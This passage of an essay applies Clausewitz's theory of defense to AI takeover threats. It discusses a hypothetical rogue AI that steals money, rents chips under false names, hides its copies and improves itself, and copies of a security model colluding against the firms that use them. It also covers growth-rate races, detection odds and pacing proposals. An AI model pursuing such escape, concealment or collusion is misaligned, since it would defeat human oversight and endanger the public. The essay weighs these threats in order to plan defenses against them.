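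If 1,000 firms rely on one AI for their defense, and it has a 5 percent chance of having a serious blind spot, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 are exposed at once. If they split into groups of 100 that use ten unrelated AIs, each with the same chance of a blind spot, it is almost impossible that all of them are exposed, but the chance that at least one group is exposed rises to 40 percent. Using different AIs therefore protects against an attacker who has to succeed nearly everywhere, but it helps one who needs to succeed only once, which is the case that makes destruction so hard to prevent.

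The attacker's choice of AI also matters, because even an inferior AI may find weaknesses that the defender's misses. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that fixes a million weaknesses and an inferior offensive one that finds only a thousand. If the better AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing to use. But if the two search differently, and each of the attacker's thousand weaknesses independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being among those the defender has fixed, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of having at least one it can use.

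Defenders' greater numbers give them an advantage in information, but only if most of them act on it quickly. Numbers don't always strengthen resistance, since a thousand badly protected firms may add more to the attacker's opportunities than to the common defense.

### Who pays for the common defense?

Clausewitz expected other states to help a defender because a conquest would upset an order that benefited most of them. Nearly every government and company would lose if a rogue actor crippled power grids or seized control of a country, so the common interest in stopping one looks even stronger than it was in Clausewitz's Europe.

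But a common interest doesn't guarantee that anyone contributes. According to Murphy and Stone, a company that loses its customers' data rarely has to pay for the harm to those customers, so it has little reason to spend money preventing it. Suppose each of 100 firms could spend $1 million on security that would save the firm itself $600,000 and the other 99 a total of $2 million. A firm that spent the money alone would lose $400,000, so none spends it, although each would be $1.6 million better off if they all did.

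Governments can change this calculation by making careless companies pay for the damage or by providing some protection themselves. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system that is supposed to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. An alliance of this kind depends on a government that can tax and punish its members, and nobody has that power over countries.

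Some states may also prefer to protect the attacker. Lohn notes that criminal hackers often live in countries that shield them from their foreign victims, and that governments sometimes direct or influence them. A government might likewise tolerate a rogue actor if the actor mainly hurt a rival. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay about defending against AI takeover, adds that some owners may want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better.

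Defenders could plausibly gain allies once the danger is obvious and threatens everyone. Before then, their position will probably be closer to Russia's in 1812, when Austria and Prussia were still on Napoleon's side.

### What wears a rogue actor down?

Clausewitz's most concrete reason for expecting an attack to weaken is that an army shrinks as it advances, as Napoleon's did on the way to Moscow. This hardly applies to software, because an AI can copy itself onto another computer without weakening the original.

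A rogue AI can copy itself more easily than it can get the computing power to run the copies. Suppose it can use 1,000 specialized chips and needs eight to run one copy at a useful speed. It can run only 125 copies at once, however many it stores. To run more, it has to buy, rent or steal more chips, and someone may notice the payments or the missing capacity. Its opponents can use large data centers openly.

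Money limits how much the actor can do at one time, but it may not stop the actor from doing something terrible. At AISI's median price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. OpenAI could refuse to serve such a customer, but the attackers described by the NCSC got around that kind of obstacle by using open models, which anyone can download, or by buying access from illegal resellers. Money is therefore a weak limit on people who want to break into computers, though it matters more to an actor that wants thousands of copies working for months.

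An attacker can also take what it needs from its victims, as Napoleon's armies did when they lived off conquered land. A rogue actor can steal money from one company and use it to rent computers from another. Karnofsky's AIs might stop being outnumbered this way, and it would happen fastest if defenders didn't notice the early thefts.

Concealment is the closest thing to a supply line in this scenario, because it gets harder to maintain as the actor expands. If each break-in has a 1 percent chance of leading investigators to the actor, the chance that they find it is about 10 percent after ten break-ins and 95 percent after 300. At some point another break-in adds more risk than strength, which is a fair equivalent of Clausewitz's culminating point.

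The NCSC found that the AI tools attackers used in November were easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. Investigators may also trace a break-in to a rented server and get no further.

Culmination therefore holds only weakly. It gives defenders an advantage over an actor that has to grow a great deal before it becomes dangerous, because growing exposes it, but it does little against one that can already cause the worst harm with the resources it has. And if the AI can improve itself, it may become more capable without acquiring more machines, so the defenders can't count on gaining from delay.

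### How would anyone shut it down?

If defenders only block attacks, the rogue actor can try again, as Frederick did after the Austrians let his army escape from the battle of Kolin. To end the danger, defenders would have to find the actor and stop it for good.

If the actor is a group of people using a company's AI, the company can close their accounts and the police can arrest them. An AI running on its own is harder to stop, because someone has to work out that the incidents have the same cause, locate the machines, get control of them and make sure no working copy is left. If there are twenty copies and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have only a 36 percent chance of finding all twenty.

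A surviving copy is less dangerous than the whole network was, because it still needs enough hardware to run on and its opponents now know what to look for. The defenders might reasonably settle for keeping it small by guarding the large data centers, replacing stolen passwords and blocking its payments. But they would have to keep doing this for as long as a copy might exist.

The law also restricts who may strike back. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights outside them. Police can act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own territory. An army or a secret service can reach further but risks starting a wider conflict. But the rogue AI can go wherever it manages to break in. The essay suggests LeCun's good AI might not have permission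 to stop the bad one.

That obstacle is serious, but legislators can reduce it by approving emergency powers in advance. Legal authority also brings advantages, such as court orders, public trust and the cooperation of the companies that own the machines, and governments can ask each other for help. The essay warns, however, that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves become a threat. An AI allowed to enter any computer in the world and shut down whatever it judges dangerous would be very useful against a rogue, but disastrous if it went wrong or someone misused it.

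Byrnes points out that people have good reason to keep a defensive AI under close control, but the AI may be too slow if a person has to approve every action. Byrnes thinks the remaining options might be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept correction from people, or building an enormous defense system.

A counterstroke is most likely to work early, while the actor runs on a few identifiable machines in countries whose governments cooperate. Clausewitz's advice to wait until the attacker has weakened would therefore usually be wrong against an actor that is still spreading.

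### An attacker who starts inside

Clausewitz's defender waits for an enemy to cross the border. A rogue AI may never have to cross one, because it may start on its developer's computers or as one of the systems its victims use every day. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes one scenario in which an AI attacks during or shortly after its development, before its makers can replace it, and another in which it first spends a long time becoming part of the economy and the government.

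In the second scenario, the defenders would have invited the attacker onto their ground and let it learn the layout. They might even have asked it to build the defenses. Lohn points out that insiders can do serious damage with modest technical skill because they already have access.

The owners would still have some advantages. They control the electricity, can record what the AI does, and can limit what it can reach before they turn it on. A laboratory that tests a model on an isolated machine has prepared its ground well, but the incidents of summer 2026 show that tests don't always stay isolated. The models involved had been told to look for weaknesses, so the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of rebellion.

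An attacker inside the defenders' own systems also weakens their advantage in numbers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 firms use the same AI model for security, and that model goes rogue. If its copies cooperate, the rogue actor faces only 100 AI-assisted defenders and controls the security systems of the other 900 firms. The copies might not cooperate, since they do different jobs under different instructions, and some might report the others. But anyone who counts on the copies to stay loyal to their firms needs a reason to expect it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, objects that people who dismiss the danger can't offer a method for demonstrably controlling even today's general-purpose systems.

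The most damaging difference from Clausewitz's case is that the defenders' own AIs may not be on their side. His defenders sometimes fought badly or surrendered too soon, but he could usually assume that they and the enemy were different people. Relying on many AI-assisted defenders requires a similar assumption, that most of the AIs will do what their owners want and that one rogue AI doesn't mean there are many.

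### Beyond computers

Results from computer security are only weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Defenders can send a software fix around the world within hours, and an attacker can strike from a laptop. Murphy and Stone point out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs access to a laboratory, directly or through others. That gives defenders more chances to intervene before an attack than they have in computing.

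If a dangerous disease gets out, though, the defenders are much worse off than a company with flawed software. Nobody can rebuild the human body to remove its weaknesses, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's reason for optimism, that a thorough defender eventually runs out of flaws to fix, has no close parallel. AI may speed up the design of vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver them. In January 2020 Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favoring the attacker at present, though it calls its ratings speculative.

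The essay also argues that if an attacker can win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, good defenses in all the others won't help. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves out attacks that depend on several fields, where a good defense in one can stop the whole attack. For example, an AI that has to steal money, hire people and get into a laboratory before it can carry out a biological attack may fail because a bank's computer security caught the theft.

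Physical force is closer to what Clausewitz wrote about. The defenders start with nearly all the soldiers, factories and fuel. A rogue AI building a robot army would need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and it would have to keep governments from noticing for months or years. It might do better to take over machines that already exist, so the defenders' advantage in weapons depends on keeping control of the computers that run those weapons. Lohn gives the example of self-driving cars without steering wheels, which nobody could drive by hand after an attack.

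## Does time favor the defenders if the rogue AI can improve itself?

Defenders need time because much of the work that might protect people from a rogue AI, such as fitting emergency controls to driverless cars, would take years. But for Clausewitz, waiting benefits a defender only if he gains strength relative to the attacker. An army deep in enemy country usually gets weaker as it waits, but an AI that can improve itself may get stronger, in which case delay helps the attacker.

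Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one.

### A race between two growth rates

Suppose the defenders start with 100 times the rogue AI's capability, but the rogue's capability doubles every two months and theirs doubles every four. After four months, the rogue is four times as capable as it was and the defenders are twice as capable, so their lead has fallen from 100-fold to 50-fold. The lead keeps halving every four months, falling to tenfold after about 13 months and disappearing after about 27.

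If the rogue doubles every *r* months and the defenders every *d* months, the defenders' lead after *t* months is 100 × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*r*).

| Rogue doubles every | Defenders double every | Lead falls to tenfold after | Lead is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
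| 4 months | 4 months | never | never |

The growth rates matter far more than the size of the initial lead. If the defenders in the second row started with 1,000 times the rogue's capability, they would gain only another 13 months.

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a scale that gives "100 times as capable" a clear meaning. The calculation also assumes that the rogue AI has to catch up with the defenders before it becomes dangerous. If it needs eight times its present capability to cause a catastrophe, it reaches that level in six months in the second row. In the last row it takes a year, even though the defenders' lead never shrinks. The defenders are safe only if they have made the catastrophe harder to cause by then.

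However, the calculation leaves out the chance that someone finds the rogue AI. If investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, it has about a 25 percent chance of going undetected for 13 months and a 6 percent chance of going undetected for 27. If their monthly chance is only 2 percent, those figures rise to 77 and 58 percent.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.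 METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Both figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check them.

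A new method can speed up AI progress for a while even if people invented it without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. They are also expensive, and some researchers use $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

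OpenAI's staff can take over when an agent fails, but a rogue AI working alone has nobody to ask. Suppose one improvement requires five such tasks in a row. At 46 percent each, the rogue AI completes all five on the first try only about 2 percent of the time. If it can tell when it has failed and retry that task, it needs an average of only about eleven attempts in total. The bigger obstacle would be a type of task it always fails. Since the success rate doubled in seven months, such obstacles may not last long.

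### Would a small rogue improve as fast?

The companies that achieved these gains have enormous data centers. These matter, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, because researchers need chips to test their ideas for better ways to train AI. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.) If labor and chips for experiments are equally important, speeding up the labor ninefold only triples the rate at which training methods improve. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so they have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace.

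Cotra concludes that AI may have had to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast for the company's overall progress to have doubled. This estimate is very uncertain, but the company's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula. Progress in methods is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times the labor gives about 3.5 times the progress with the same chips, and ten times the progress with ten times the chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add research chips as AI made its researchers more productive. After accounting for those extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself.

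By the same formula, a rogue AI with a hundredth of a company's chips would improve its methods a hundredth as fast. Its labor runs on chips too, so it has only about a hundredth of the company's labor. To double its capability in half the time the defenders need, as it did in the growth race above, the rogue would need some advantage that makes up for its lack of chips.

A rogue AI that is behind can copy others' discoveries by reading published research or stealing a company's notes. It may therefore improve quickly at first, then slow down as it gets closer to the leaders and has less left to copy. Assuming a constant growth rate ignores this change in speed. A rogue that depends on copying is more likely to come close to the defenders than to overtake them, though coming close may be enough if it only wants to destroy.

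Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides some support for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which helps the rogue AI because algorithms are much easier to steal than data centers. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

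Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A small rogue AI with 1,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than six years to do 10²⁶, while a company with 200,000 such chips would need about twelve days. The rogue would do better to improve a finished model than to train a new one from scratch.

### How far behind are the open models?

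A rogue AI can also keep up without doing any research, by switching to a better open model whenever someone publishes one. In late 2026 the best open models were some months behind the leading public models. The AI companies are further ahead than that because they also have stronger models they haven't released, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

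Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best public model, which is three months behind the best unreleased one. If capability doubles every four months, the company with the unreleased model is nearly five times as capable as a rogue with the open one. If capability doubles every two months, the same nine-month lag makes the company more than twenty times as capable. So if AI progress speeds up while the lag in months stays the same, the company's lead in capability grows.

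Most defenders don't benefit from that lead, however. A hospital can't use an unreleased model, so it is at best six months ahead of the rogue. If it still relies on last year's security software, it may be behind.

### Who gains from a quiet year?

The argument that time favors the rogue starts from its ability to hide. An AI that has escaped could spend a year stealing small sums, renting computers under false names and improving its methods, with each improvement making the next one easier. Because nobody would see a reason to hurry, the rogue could rehearse in private and attack when it expected to win. Clausewitz advised a state with worsening prospects to strike first, but the defenders would have trouble doing so because they wouldn't know where the rogue was and might not know it existed.

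Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a pause until people are much better at keeping AI secure and making sure it does what they intend.

A takeover that soon is easier to imagine from AIs inside a large company, which already work on its computers and help train their successors, than from a fugitive with 1,000 rented chips. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If an AI in that position were secretly working against its owners, their computing power would speed up its progress.

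People who think time favors the defenders can point out that the defenders own most of the chips, can also use AI to improve their own AI, and can use the delay to repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Repairs can make the race less important. Suppose a rogue AI will be able to shut down a country's power grid in 13 months, and the grid's operators need 18 months to replace their vulnerable software. If AI helps them do it in nine months, they will finish before the rogue can attack, even though it is still catching up. Some repairs, such as the mathematical proofs about software, also stay useful as the attacker improves.

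But defenders who own most of the chips don't necessarily use them for defense. Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can use. Much of that goes into building the next model, which doesn't protect a water company with an unpatched server.

Time probably favors the defenders against a small rogue outside the large companies, provided that they keep looking for it and carry out their repairs. The rogue would have trouble growing fast without chips, and getting chips would make it easier to find. A rogue inside a company that trusts it with research has neither problem. In that case, delay helps the defenders only if their ability to check the AI's actions improves faster than its ability to fool them.

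### Can governments create time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one.

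Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that the most dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. The actual delay would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

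A wait could also backfire, since a rogue wouldn't comply with it. Suppose a rogue is already free and improves without help from the companies, as in the growth race. If the waits lengthen the defenders' doubling time from four months to six, the defenders lose their lead after 20 months instead of 27. But if the rogue depends on copying the companies' models, the waits slow it too. And if no rogue exists yet, the waits give testers a chance to catch a dangerous model before it helps design its successor.

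Anthropic's promise to wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so the company can use a new model to find and repair security flaws from the first day. A law with the same exception would slow the defenders' AI research without slowing their repairs.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so an agreement between countries is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian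 states might get ahead. They disagree more about whether a country can gain much time by acting alone than about whether time is useful.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested tying the wait to progress in safety. Companies would agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and none would pass a limit until it had reached a certain level of skill in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This is closer to Clausewitz's advice than waiting a fixed number of days, because Clausewitz told the defender who had withdrawn to act when the balance of strength had shifted as far as it would.

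Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

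### What would show whose side time is on?

A hidden rogue AI's growth can't be measured directly, but a company could test how fast a small one would grow by giving two research teams the same AI, one with the usual number of chips and the other with a thousandth as many, and comparing how much each team improves its models over three months. If the team with fewer chips kept up, it would seem realistic that a small rogue could keep pace with the defenders. If that team barely progressed, defenders would have much more reason to wait.

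Testers could also repeat the British government's Zero Energy test with each new model, giving one copy time to secure the network before another attacks it. If the attacks succeeded less often with each generation, time would favor the defenders, at least on well-run networks. For ordinary companies, it would be more useful to track how many days they take to install a fix and how many days attackers take to exploit the flaw.

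Anthropic proposes to report three measurements that are relevant to a rogue AI inside a company: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. It would be a bad sign if AI's share of the research kept rising while oversight stayed the same. Independent evaluators would need to check the figures, since an AI that leads the research may also help produce them.

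Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If every new model passed a series of tests, those tests would no longer show how fast either side is improving.
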